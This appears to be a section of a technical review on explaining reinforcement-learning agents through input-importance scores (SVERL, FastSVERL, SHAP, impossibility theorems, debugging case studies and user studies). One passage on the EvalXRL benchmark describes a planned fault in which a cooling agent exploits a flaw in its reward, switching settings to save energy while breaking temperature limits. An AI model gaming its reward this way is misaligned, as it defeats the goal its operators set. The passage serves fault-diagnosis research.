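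The four-legged robot's policy therefore relied mostly on its wavelet encoder, but when Heyrman and colleagues trained policies with only one encoder, the unstructured one worked better on that robot. The humanoid's policy barely used the wavelet encoder, although a policy trained with that encoder alone could also track movements. In both cases, a policy's reliance on an encoder was a poor predictor of how well a new policy would work with that encoder alone. The researchers ran the shuffling test on only one trained policy per robot, so another training run might have produced a policy that relied on a different encoder.

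The choice of performance measure also affects whether an input appears useful. Shuffling both encoders increased the four-legged robot's joint errors but raised its success rate from 89.5% to 99.5%, so both encoders appear harmful when judged by success rate. The robot may have avoided falls because it no longer followed difficult movements closely.

*Observation Space Matters* (2020) describes an earlier attempt to choose a new policy's inputs by permuting those of a trained one. The method also used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the search selected worse sets of inputs without dropout. A plausible reason is that dropout discourages a network from relying on just one of several redundant inputs, so how much it relies on an input better indicates how useful that input could be.

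### The memory of a stumble

An earlier study applied both kinds of test to the same question. In *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020) trained a controller for the ANYmal robot that used no cameras or foot-contact sensors. The controller received up to two seconds of past readings, mainly from the robot's joints and inertial sensor. With it, the robot walked through mud, snow and thick vegetation. When a foot caught on a step, the robot lifted that foot higher on the next swing, a reflex nobody had programmed.

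To find out which past readings the reflex used, they computed the derivative of the foot's height command with respect to every reading in the record. They then added up the absolute values for each moment:

$$M_i = \sum_j \left|\frac{\partial h}{\partial H_{i,j}}\right|$$

Here $h$ is the height command and $H_{i,j}$ is reading $j$ at moment $i$. Moments can be compared fairly because each moment's total includes the same readings in the same units. Adding derivatives in different units would be a problem when comparing sensors.

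The foot hit the step at about 2.1 seconds. The readings from that moment kept high scores while the robot climbed, and the leg's joint readings from the collision still stood out at 3.4 seconds. The scores had no such peak at similar points in the stride on flat ground. This supports the idea that the policy used the collision to set the foot's height.

Lee and colleagues also trained controllers with memories ranging from 0.02 to 2 seconds, five times for each length. Memory length made little difference on even slopes. On steps, controllers with short memories failed more often, especially when the rear legs reached the step. When a sideways force of 50 newtons pushed the robot, the controller with the longest memory strayed 35.5% less from its course than the one with the shortest.

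Yu and colleagues had found that current readings were much more important than earlier ones, but they tested only balance recovery, with readings from just two earlier time steps. Lee and colleagues' results suggest that the usefulness of memory depends on the task. A robot on an even slope can rely mostly on its current state, while a robot climbing a step benefits from a memory of where its foot hit the edge.

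## A simulated taxi: importance for the action and for the return

An input can matter for the action an agent takes without mattering for how well the agent does. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) introduced SVERL, a framework based on this difference. SVERL now computes separate Shapley values for the agent's action, the return it obtains, and the return that the agent or an observer predicts.

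### A light at a fork

Suppose a delivery robot reaches a fork in the road. Its only input is a light that points left half the time and right the other half. The robot always goes the way the light points, and both roads take ten minutes.

When the light points right, the robot turns right with probability 1. Averaged over all its trips, the probability of turning right is 0.5, so the light gets a score of 0.5 for the action. The light's score for the return is 0, because the robot would arrive just as quickly if it picked a road at random. Beechey and colleagues use a similar junction with a road sign to warn that a high score for the action doesn't mean the sign helps the agent perform well.

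If the robot also has a wind sensor but drives the same way in any wind, the wind reading scores 0 for the action. It also scores 0 for the return, because hiding the reading from the robot wouldn't change how it drives. But a headwind slows the robot down, so the reading helps predict the arrival time, and during a headwind it gets a negative score for the predicted return.

### Three value functions

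All three kinds of score use the ordinary Shapley formula, each with its own value function $v(S)$ for a set $S$ of known inputs. The scores also depend on which states the agent visits. Let $p^\pi(x' \mid x_S)$ be the probability that an agent with policy $\pi$ is in state $x'$, given that the inputs in $S$ have their current values.

For an action $a$ in state $x$, the value function is

$$v_{\text{action}}(S) = \sum_{x'} p^\pi(x' \mid x_S)\,\pi(a \mid x')$$

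This is the average probability of the action over all visited states that match the known inputs. Computing it for every action gives a reduced policy, $\pi_S$, which depends only on the inputs in $S$. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, the 2025 extension of SVERL, proves that no other policy restricted to those inputs approximates the original more closely in mean squared error.

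The value function for the return lets the agent act on this reduced policy:

$$v_{\text{return}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[G_t \mid x_t = x;\ \pi_S \text{ in state } x,\ \pi \text{ in all other states}\big]$$

The agent has only partial information whenever it is in state $x$ and full information in every other state. An input can therefore have a nonzero score only if it changes what the agent does in $x$.

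For the prediction, $\hat V(x')$ is an estimate of the return from state $x'$:

$$v_{\text{prediction}}(S) = \sum_{x'} p^\pi(x' \mid x_S)\,\hat V(x')$$

Here the policy never changes. The agent still sees every input, but the formula gives the best prediction for someone who knows only the inputs in $S$.

These are conditional Shapley values, so an input can get credit for carrying information even if the network doesn't use it. The reduced policy also handles missing information as well as possible, unlike a real network whose sensor has failed.

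### A grid with five squares

One of the small worlds in the 2025 extension has five squares and a goal. The agent starts in square 1 or square 2 with equal probability. From square 1 it moves east to square 2, then north through squares 3 and 4 to the goal. It never enters the fifth square. The agent loses 1 point for each move, even if it hits a wall and stays in place, and gains 10 for reaching the goal. Its inputs are its column and row.

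Every trip passes through squares 2, 3 and 4, but only half the trips include square 1. The agent therefore spends 1/7 of its moves in square 1 and 2/7 in each of the other three.

The explanation of the return from square 1 starts with both inputs hidden. The reduced policy then moves north with probability 6/7 and east with probability 1/7. North leads into a wall, so the agent needs seven attempts on average to move east. The return from square 2 is 7, so the expected return from square 1 is $-7 + 7 = 0$.

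If the agent knows only the row, it could be in square 1 or 2, and square 2 is twice as likely. It then moves east with probability 1/3 and needs three attempts on average, for an expected return of 4. The column alone identifies square 1, because the agent never visits the other square in that column. It moves east immediately and gets 6. The Shapley values for the return are

$$\phi_{\text{column}} = \tfrac12\big[(6-0)+(6-4)\big] = 4, \qquad \phi_{\text{row}} = \tfrac12\big[(4-0)+(6-6)\big] = 2$$

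Applying the three value functions to squares 1 and 2 gives these scores:

| Square | What the score explains | Column | Row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Probability of moving east | 0.76 | 0.10 |
| 1 | Return | 4 | 2 |
| 1 | Predicted return | −1.19 | −0.52 |
| 2 | Probability of moving north | 0.24 | −0.10 |
| 2 | Return | 0.33 | −0.17 |
| 2 | Predicted return | 0.31 | −1.02 |

In square 1, the column is eight times as important as the row for the action, but only twice as important for the return. Knowing the row raises the probability of moving east only from 1/7 to 1/3, but this cuts the average number of attempts needed to move east from seven to three.

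In square 2, the row has a negative score for the return because knowing only the row makes square 1 seem more likely, which raises the probability of moving east, into a wall. The negative predictions in square 1 have a different cause. Square 1 is the furthest from the goal, so learning that the agent is there lowers the prediction, even though both coordinates help the agent.

These return scores are for a decision in one square. Beechey and colleagues also computed global scores for this grid by hiding the inputs in every square and averaging the results over the squares the agent visits. The column scored 1.43 and the row 0.64.

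### The taxi

In the Taxi benchmark, an agent picks up a passenger on a small grid and drives them to a destination. Its four inputs are the taxi's column, the taxi's row, the passenger's location (one of four marked squares, or in the taxi) and the destination. The agent loses 1 point for each action, earns 20 for a successful delivery, and loses a further 10 for trying to pick up or drop off the passenger in the wrong place.

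In the first state that Beechey and colleagues examined, the taxi is driving south to collect the passenger. The passenger's location has by far the highest score for the action and also contributes a lot to the return. The destination has a negative score for both. If the agent observes the destination but not the passenger's location, it becomes more likely to drive towards the destination too early.

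In the second state, the taxi is driving the passenger to the destination. The passenger's location and the destination now have similarly high scores for the action, and the scores for the return follow the same pattern. The passenger's location lowered the predicted return in the first state but raises it now because the delivery is closer to completion.

The 2023 analysis mistakenly reported that, in the first state, the row contributed much more to the return than the column. The explanation was that an agent that knows its column but not its row might try to pick up the passenger in the wrong square and lose 10 points. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* later corrected this, because the researchers had accidentally swapped the two scores, and the column contributes more. Their reasoning wasn't entirely wrong, but it covered only some combinations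 of known inputs. A Shapley value averages over all of them, so a plausible explanation based on one combination can fit either ranking.

The researchers were more careful with Minesweeper, played on a 16-square grid with two hidden mines. In one state, the unopened squares that hid the mines had negative scores for the return. The researchers suspected this was because seeing a square as unopened made the agent more likely to open it. They checked the scores for the action of opening each square, and these were positive. This supports their explanation, although both sets of scores rely on the same reduced policy.

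### What earlier SHAP studies explained

Beechey and colleagues criticise earlier studies that applied SHAP to an agent's value function, its estimate of the return, as if this explained the agent's behaviour or performance. In a simpler grid, moving north is best in every square, so the agent acts the same when its coordinates are hidden. The predicted return for moving north is 8 in the two lower squares and 9 in the two upper ones, averaging 8.5. In a lower square, the row therefore gets a score of −0.5 for the prediction, although it contributes 0 to the return itself.

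Tic-tac-toe has the opposite problem. When the agent must block its opponent's winning move, the opponent's two marks have the highest scores for the return, as they should. But every square scores 0 for the prediction, because an optimal agent always draws against a perfect opponent, so the predicted return is 0 in every state. The derivative of the largest Q-value, which was used for the flight-routing agent, also explains a prediction, so it has the same limitation.

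SHAP scores for a policy explain the action, but *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* criticizes how some studies computed them. If the output is the number that labels the chosen action, averaging these numbers can be meaningless, as with the linear stand-ins for Lunar Lander. SVERL avoids this by averaging the probability of each action separately.

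The same objection has been made to Wang and colleagues' crane study, but it is weak there because the crane has only two actions. The average of the two action numbers determines the probability of each action, so the average still has a clear meaning. The choice of baseline is a more serious problem in that study.

SVERL's return scores have a weakness when applied to sensor readings. They measure the effect of hiding inputs in a single state, but a controller that reads decimal numbers many times a second may never return to exactly the same state. The inputs would then be hidden for only one command, and one poor command among hundreds rarely matters, as with the flight-routing agent's turns. Every input could therefore score close to 0 for the return, even if the agent would crash without it. The global version suits such controllers better because it hides the inputs throughout the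 run. SVERL's published examples are all small grids, games and road-sign problems, so they don't test this.

### Explaining a habit

Sometimes a pattern of actions needs explaining, rather than any single action. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music recommender that plays the same song for 10% of requests. The song may be a reasonable choice each time, but the system chooses it too often.

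A behaviour measure is any function $m(\pi)$ that turns a policy into a number, with higher values for policies that show the behaviour more strongly. In practice, it is the average of some function of the policy's output over a fixed set of observations. For a car, the measure could be the average probability of accelerating when another vehicle is close ahead.

The measure uses only the policy's choices, not their consequences. A more slippery road could cause more accidents without changing $m(\pi)$, as long as the policy and the observations stay the same. The delivery robot's wind sensor would also score 0 on such a measure, because the robot drives the same way whatever the wind reading is.

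Rachum and colleagues propose adapting SVERL to explain behaviour measures instead of the return. The natural value function would be $v(S) = m(\pi_S)$, the strength of the behaviour when the agent sees only the inputs in $S$. They haven't implemented this, so it isn't yet known whether the scores would help find the cause of an unwanted behaviour.

### The cost of exact scores

Exact Shapley values require $v(S)$ for every subset $S$ of the inputs, and each additional input doubles the number of subsets. The taxi's four inputs have 16 subsets, Minesweeper's 16 inputs have 65,536, and 36 inputs would have about 69 billion. Computing each $v(S)$ also requires averaging over the visited states. Importance for the return requires a new estimate of the agent's performance for every combination of state and subset.

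Beechey and Şimşek developed FastSVERL, which trains neural networks to estimate these quantities. To explain an action, the first network learns the value function. It receives a state in which a special value replaces the hidden readings, and outputs an estimate $\hat\pi_S(a \mid x)$ of the action's probability. Training minimises the squared error

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\pi(a \mid x) - \hat\pi_S(a \mid x)\big)^2\Big]$$

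over visited states, actions and random subsets. Suppose that two equally common states look identical once some readings are hidden, and that the agent brakes in one but not in the other. The network has to give the same answer for both, and 0.5 minimises its error. It therefore learns the average that the value function requires, without anyone having to list the matching states.

A second network then predicts the scores of all the inputs at once. It trains with the same weighted regression as KernelSHAP, but on many states together, so it can score a new state immediately. Its predictions may not add up to the right total, so a final step divides the difference equally among the inputs. If two scores should add up to 1 but the network predicts 0.55 and 0.35, both rise by 0.05, to 0.6 and 0.4.

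Explaining the return needs one more network, which estimates how well the agent would do from each state with each subset of inputs hidden. This network learns from the agent's experience in much the same way as a DQN.

### How accurate FastSVERL is

Beechey and Şimşek checked the networks on a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, with eight inputs and 53 states, where they could compute the exact values. The mean squared error fell below 0.01 for the action's value function, the return's value function and the final return scores. For a probability, a mean squared error just under 0.01 would mean a typical error of almost 0.1, which is a fifth of the light's score of 0.5. Errors carried over from one network to the next, so the later networks were less accurate when they learned from estimates instead of exact values.

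The action networks were then trained on three much larger versions of the game, with 24, 30 and 36 inputs. The largest has at least 280 billion states. In all three, the first network needed between 1.1 and 1.3 million training updates and the second between 0.7 and 0.8 million, so the amount of training needed hardly grew. But computing exact scores is infeasible for games of this size, and the second network's low training error shows only that it agrees with the first network, which may be wrong.

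The first network is unnecessary if, at each training step, the computer draws one visited state that matches the known inputs and uses the agent's action probability there. A single draw is noisy but correct on average. In the small game, this shortcut halved the total training time and gave scores about as accurate as those from a network trained on exact values.

FastSVERL can also learn alongside an agent that is still training. When the agent's policy changed quickly, the error in the scores rose sharply if the explanation networks received only one or two updates per agent update. With 10 or 50 updates, the error stayed fairly low.

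For sensor readings, the hardest step is finding matching states. A temperature of 8.13 degrees may appear only once in a recording, leaving no other states to average over. Beechey and Şimşek suggest learning a model of the visited states that could fill these gaps. Their experiments cover only agents that choose from a fixed list of actions, so the method is untested on controllers like those of the robot arm or the four-legged robots.

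### SHAP rankings and lost return

Ordinary SHAP scores are much easier to compute for such controllers, but they explain only the action. In *Exploring the Reliability of SHAP Values in Reinforcement Learning*, Engelhardt, Lange and colleagues tested how well these scores predict each input's effect on the return. They trained agents on six simulated control tasks with 8 to 27 numerical inputs and up to eight continuous actions. One task was Lunar Lander with continuous engine thrust, and in the other five, bodies had to move forwards as fast as possible.

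They first checked how many background states KernelSHAP needs by computing scores for 1,000 states with background sets of different sizes and comparing them with the scores from a background set of 1,000. With random background states, the error shrank roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of background states. Choosing representative states by clustering gave smaller errors. On Lunar Lander, their fitted curves give an error of about 0.11 for 20 random states and 0.045 for 20 clustered ones, in units of the actions' standard deviation.

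Five background states were enough to bring the error well below the normal variation in the scores. Using a small set saves time, because computing the scores for 1,000 states could take hours with a large background set, while clustering took at most a few minutes. But the test shows only that a small set can replace a larger one from the same episodes. A background drawn from different states could still give different scores, as the crane example showed.

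To compare the scores with the return, the researchers calculated an overall importance for each input $j$:

$$I_j = \frac{1}{A}\sum_{i=1}^{A}\frac{1}{\sigma_i}\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big|\phi_{j,i}^{(n)}\big|\right)$$

Here $\phi_{j,i}^{(n)}$ is the input's SHAP score for action $i$ in state $n$, $N$ is now the number of states scored, $A$ is the number of actions, and $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of action $i$. Dividing by $\sigma_i$ stops an action with a large range from dominating the average.

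They then replaced one input at a time with its average value and ran the agent for 100 episodes. If the scores predict performance, hiding a more important input should leave a lower return, so the correlation should be negative:

| Task | Inputs | Actions | Correlation between importance and remaining return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 8 | 2 | −0.91 |
| Lunar Lander | 8 | 2 | −0.83 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 6 | −0.69 |
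| Ant | 27 | 8 | −0.56 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 6 | −0.53 |
| Hopper | 11 | 3 | −0.04 |

The importance scores are a useful guide to the return for Swimmer and Lunar Lander, although each correlation uses only eight inputs. They account for 28% of the variation in the return for HalfCheetah and almost none for Hopper.

Hopper falls easily, and hiding any of its inputs led to almost the same collapse. In the other tasks too, the low-importance inputs that did serious damage when hidden tended to be those that keep the robot upright or within safe limits. A small change in an action can tip a robot over, but SHAP measures only the size of that change.

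Engelhardt and colleagues also retrained Hopper agents, each with one input set to zero throughout. The original agent scored about 3,660 with all its inputs. Most of the retrained agents reached roughly 3,000 or more, except those without the torso angle, the thigh angle or the foot's angular velocity. The task therefore doesn't require every input, even though the original agent depended on all of them.

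An average return can also hide very different outcomes when an input is missing. Without the angle of its front tip, the Swimmer agent either swam very well or came to a standstill. It still received the tip's angular velocity, but that is zero at both ends of each swing, so the agent couldn't tell which side the tip was on. Hiding inputs one at a time also misses their combined effects. Inputs that made little difference individually often caused a complete breakdown when the researchers hid several together.

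Shapley values for the return would account for both the falls and these combinations. Engelhardt and colleagues considered using the return of a whole episode as the value function but left this for later work because of the computing time. Hopper's 11 inputs have 2,048 subsets, so running 100 episodes for each would take about 205,000 episodes. Ant's 27 inputs have over 134 million subsets, so its scores would have to be estimated from a sample.

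## Faulty agents: whether importance scores help find what is wrong

A developer whose agent misbehaves needs only help locating the fault, not a complete account of the agent's inputs. Xiong and colleagues describe how engineers at NetEase used SHAP scores for this while debugging bots for Naraka: Bladepoint, a multiplayer fighting game.

Expert players follow a basic attack, LeftAttack, directly with the skill ShengLong, but the bots tended to use LeftAttack twice before ShengLong. The engineers would normally guess a cause, test it and adjust the bot, which takes many slow rounds of training. This time they recorded many fights and applied TabularSHAP, which computes importance scores from decision trees trained to imitate the agent.

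They first analyzed all the fights together. The inputs with the most influence on ShengLong were whether the skill was available, where the bot was in its sequence of combined moves, its high hit points, whether another skill was available, and whether the opponent was on the ground. These results matched the engineers' intuition, and they concluded that the model was working normally overall.

Next they examined a fight in which the bot used LeftAttack at steps 10 and 11 and ShengLong at step 12. To find out why it had not used ShengLong at step 11, they looked at that step's scores for ShengLong instead of those for LeftAttack. The main factor against ShengLong was the input that marks the skill as available, which was 0.

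The scores did not show that the 0 was wrong, because a skill can be unavailable for good reasons. The engineers had to find that out themselves, and they traced the error to a bug in the programming interface. After an attack, the software failed to register that the bot was still on the ground, so it marked ShengLong as unavailable. Once the engineers fixed the bug, the bots learned the expert sequence.

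The analysis of all the fights didn't reveal the fault, even though it ranked the faulty input first. Availability ought to matter most for whether a bot uses a skill, so that ranking looked right with or without the bug. The analysis of one fight succeeded because the engineers already knew which step to examine and which action was missing. They could have found the same 0 by printing the availability flag at step 11, but the scores showed them which input to print. That could save a lot of time with an agent like NetEase's basketball player, which has 520 inputs. Xiong and colleagues don't compare the diagnosis with one made without scores, so the actual saving is unknown.

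### Which faults could show up in the scores

*Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) proposes EvalXRL, a benchmark of deliberately broken agents. The benchmark had no results at publication, but its list of planned faults is useful for working out what importance scores could reveal.

Suppose a temperature sensor in a data centre reads 5 °C too high. An importance score depends only on the policy, its inputs and the baseline, so a true temperature of 22 °C reported as 27 °C gets the same score as a true 27 °C. If the cooling command has a constant weight of 0.1 on this reading and the baseline is 22 °C, the score is 0.5 in both cases. If the baseline comes from recordings made with the faulty sensor, the error cancels out and the score is 0. A high score could persuade an engineer to check the sensor, but the engineer would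 need a second thermometer to establish that the reading is wrong.

Another cooling agent trains on summer weather and then has to work in winter. Importance scores are more likely to help here, as long as the baseline comes from the training data. Suppose that the outdoor temperature also has a weight of 0.1, and that it ranged from 15 to 35 °C in training, with an average of 25 °C. Its score stayed between −1 and 1 throughout training, but at −5 °C it is −3. This clearly signals unfamiliar weather, but so would a plot of the outdoor temperature. With winter readings as the baseline, the score would be close to 0 on an ordinary winter day. With either baseline, the score doesn't show whether the agent's command suits the weather.

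Several faults concern an agent that collects treasure on a small grid, where a large treasure is worth 10 points and a small one is worth 1. One fault lowers the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.3, which gives the agent a short planning horizon. A second cuts the large treasure's reward to 1.5. A third clips the rewards during training, so that both kinds of treasure count the same. Suppose that the agent can collect either two small treasures, on its second and third moves, or one large treasure on its sixth. These are the discounted returns it learns to expect:

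| Fault | Two small treasures | One large treasure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.97 | 9.51 |
| Discount factor of 0.3 | 0.39 | 0.02 |
| Large treasure worth 1.5 | 1.97 | 1.43 |
| Rewards clipped at 1 | 1.97 | 0.95 |

All three faults send the agent to the small treasures, so the importance scores for its action could look alike, high for the small treasures' positions and low for the large treasure's. The scores would show that the agent neglects the large treasure, which anyone watching it could see, but not which fault is the cause. The predicted return is much lower with the short horizon than with the other two faults, but a developer can read that number directly, without computing how much each input contributed to it.

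In other planned faults, the agent exploits a flaw in its reward. One cooling agent keeps switching its temperature settings back and forth, which saves energy in the short term but breaks the temperature limits over longer periods. If the previous setting is among its inputs, a strong score against repeating that setting could show how the agent keeps switching. The scores would not show why it learned to switch, because they don't cover the reward.

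Some faults occur after the policy has made its decision. If the valve controller commands a full opening and the valve sticks halfway, every importance score still explains the command to open fully. Natan, Stern and Kalech (2026), in *Diagnosing Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning based Systems*, collected runs in which the executed action sometimes differs from the chosen one, using seven standard environments, including Cart Pole and Taxi. For such faults, they suggest comparing the states the agent reached with those a simulator predicts for its chosen actions. If the environment is deterministic and every state is recorded, the first mismatch identifies a failed action.

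### The impossibility theorem

Even when a score points to the right input, an engineer usually wants to know what the agent would do if that reading changed, for instance after somebody recalibrates the sensor. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that SHAP and integrated gradients can be no better than guessing at predicting this.

A valve controller that reads only the temperature is enough to show the problem. With a single input, both methods must give it the whole difference between the current output and the baseline output. Here are four possible policies, with a current temperature of 8 degrees above target and a baseline of 0:

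| How the opening varies with temperature | At 0 | At 8 | Attribution | At 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Rises until 6 degrees, then falls | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Rises until 5 degrees, then stays level | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Falls until 4 degrees, then rises | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.9 |

The first three policies have the same attribution, but one more degree makes the first open the valve further, the second close it a little and the third leave it where it is. The fourth has an attribution of 0 but responds to the extra degree exactly as the first does. So raising an input with a positive score may not raise the output, and an input with a score of zero can still have an effect.

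Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any behaviour near the current reading and any attribution, there is a policy that has both. They prove this by keeping a policy the same near the current reading and changing it further away, where the baseline readings lie, until the attribution takes the required value.

Now suppose that an engineer uses the attributions to decide whether the opening rises or falls with temperature. Let sensitivity be the lowest probability of a correct answer over all rising policies, and specificity the lowest over all falling ones. The theorem is

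$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

If the engineer's rule is right at least 90% of the time for every rising policy, it can't guarantee more than 10% accuracy for the falling ones. Answering "rising" at random 90% of the time, without looking at the policy, gives the same guarantee.

The theorem applies under these conditions:

- The scores add up to the difference from the baseline output. If the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each score also depends only on that input's own function. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both requirements.
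- The input varies continuously, or at least takes more than a few values. NetEase's availability flag, which is either 0 or 1, doesn't qualify.
- The baseline includes readings outside the range of changes that the engineer is asking about.
- The possible models include ones that can bend freely away from the current state. Neural networks of reasonable size can do this, but linear policies can't.

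For a linear policy, dividing the attribution by the change in the reading gives the reading's exact weight. De Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen's flight controller was close to linear within short time segments, which is why the slopes of its SHAP plots were informative.

The theorem covers the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested networks produced by ordinary training. They used five datasets of numerical or categorical inputs, such as credit applications and measurements of wine, and three image datasets, and trained ten networks on each. They then checked how well each attribution method could predict whether the output would rise or fall, or change much at all, when one input moved by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every case. Derivatives did much better on some of the non-image datasets, but not on images. The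 networks were prediction models, not agents, but the results suggest that the problem is not confined to the worst case.

Derivatives have a guarantee of their own, because they correctly identify sensitivity to a small enough change. For larger changes, the engineer can test the policy directly. To learn what the valve does at 9 degrees, it is enough to enter a 9 and read the output. Bilodeau and colleagues also calculated how many such tests are needed to find out whether an input matters anywhere within a distance $\delta$ of its current value. If the output changes by at most $L$ per unit of input, then $n$ random tests detect a change of size $\varepsilon$ with probability

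$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, five tests are enough for 92%. Varying ten inputs together takes about 20,000 tests for a similar result, which is still practical for a small policy network. The tests cover only the command, so finding the effect on the return requires running the agent.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) also ties the value of an explanation to restrictions on the model. It calls an explanation informative only if it adds information about the model's behaviour beyond the prediction itself. Derivatives are not informative in this sense for functions that change only in jumps, such as the crane's chosen action.

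*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. If the valve has two pressure gauges that nearly always agree, one training run may produce a policy that relies on the first gauge, and the next may produce an equally good policy that relies on the second. A faithful ranking has to change with the policy, and a developer who compares scores before and after retraining could easily mistake this change for a new fault.

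### What people learn from explanations

Scores may still help people in practice, as they did at NetEase. Researchers have tested this in controlled studies, but those below all used agents that play from images or image-like maps.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) reports a study of 124 people with no training in AI. They watched an agent play a simple strategy game and predicted which of four map areas it would attack next. The agent's input was seven image layers showing the units and their health. One group saw no explanations, a second saw perturbation saliency maps, a third saw bars that split each action's predicted return by type of reward, and a fourth saw both the maps and the bars. After 14 decisions, the participants described how the agent worked.

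The group with both explanations gave significantly better descriptions than the group with none (p = 0.005). Across all groups, the reward bars had a significant benefit (p = 0.012) but the saliency maps did not (p = 0.086). No group's predictions improved over time. At three of the decisions, the people with both explanations predicted worst and those with none predicted best, apparently because some tried to take everything they had seen into account.

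The agent also had a real fault. It predicted heavy penalties for harming friendly units even when it attacked enemies, because its estimates still accounted for the random attacks it had made while exploring in training. Only eight participants noticed, and all eight had seen the reward bars. This makes sense because the bars directly displayed the predicted rewards, which were where the fault lay. The same kind of display might help with the badly weighted treasure.

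Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, hid the player's ship from a Space Invaders agent. The agent scored about as well as a normal one, and people watching videos couldn't reliably tell the two apart. Sixty participants then saw game screens, each paired with a second screen on which the agent would have acted differently, with the differences highlighted. For half of the participants, the second screen was an altered version generated by a neural network, and for the rest it was the most similar real screen from a large set of recordings.

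| Altered screens | Found the faulty agent before | After | Named the exact fault after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | 57% | 90% | 60% |
| Real | 63% | 47% | 17% |

Both groups had the same chance to reconsider, so a second look alone can't explain the first group's improvement. The generated screens worked because the ones for the faulty agent never showed the ship moving. The real screens often differed from the original in many irrelevant ways.

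These explanations were not importance scores, but such scores should be able to reveal a missing input, as they revealed the faulty connection in the highway study.

Saliency maps had helped students recognise an overfitted Breakout agent, but they were much less useful for identifying an agent's goal. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained Ms. Pac-Man agents with four different goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life quickly. They asked 100 participants to identify each agent's goal from an explanation, where random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Participants were correct 53.0% of the time with videos of the agent in a similar situation during training, 34.9% with summaries of expected rewards, 28.7% with descriptions of the next action and 22.5% with SARFA's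 saliency maps.

When participants used the saliency maps, their most common answer was wrong for all four goals. They were confident or very confident in 188 of their 400 answers, but only about 24% of those 188 were correct. SARFA was designed to explain a single action, so the comparison doesn't test its intended use, and some participants found the tasks confusing. Still, a developer who has to work out a faulty agent's goal would face the same difficulty.

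Predicting the next action is a fairer test for a saliency map. In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018) found that maps of important objects were no more helpful than plain screenshots for predicting a Pac-Man agent's behaviour, and no less. Even a map that helped with single actions might not be enough for debugging. In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) point out that agents often take hundreds or thousands of actions to reach a goal, so a developer might have to review hundreds of explanations.

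### Measuring repairs

EvalXRL would test explanations on the task that matters most to a developer, repairing the agent. A coding language model takes the developer's place. It receives a broken agent, the source code and one explanation method, which it can use repeatedly to test its ideas. It can also run experiments and retrain the agent. Scoring takes place in a separate environment that the model can't alter, and neither that environment nor the one the model works in has internet access.

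If $P$ is the agent's performance, the repair score is

$$\frac{P_{\text{repaired}} - P_{\text{broken}}}{P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{broken}}}$$

limited to the range from 0 to 1. Suppose that an agent earns 100 points without the fault, 40 with it and 85 after the repair. The score is 45/60, or 0.75.

The language model may be able to fix much of this without help, so the first control gives it no explanation method. If it reaches 0.5 without one, the method gets credit for only 0.25. A second control gives it a plain description of the fault, which indicates how well it could do with a nearly perfect explanation. Rachum and colleagues plan at least six runs for each combination of fault and method.

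Rachum and colleagues expect at least one method to make repairs worse for some fault, by drawing attention to a real symptom that isn't the cause. For example, the treasure agent's low score for the large treasure could mislead the language model into adjusting the inputs instead of the reward. They also cite ALMANACS, a 2023 benchmark that tested whether explanations helped a language model predict behaviour. None of the explanation methods did better than giving no explanation.

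EvalXRL's planned tasks include cooling and traffic control, so it could provide the evidence on numerical inputs that the studies with people lack. Its results might not carry over to human engineers, though, because language models read lists of numbers differently from how people read charts. Rachum and colleagues left the first trial to a follow-up paper, which had not appeared by early December 2026. They plan to start with the first three or four methods on their list, and saliency and attribution are fourth.

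The language model also has access to the source code, which makes it harder for importance scores to improve its repairs. If it can read in the code that the discount factor is 0.3, it may repair the agent just as well without the scores.
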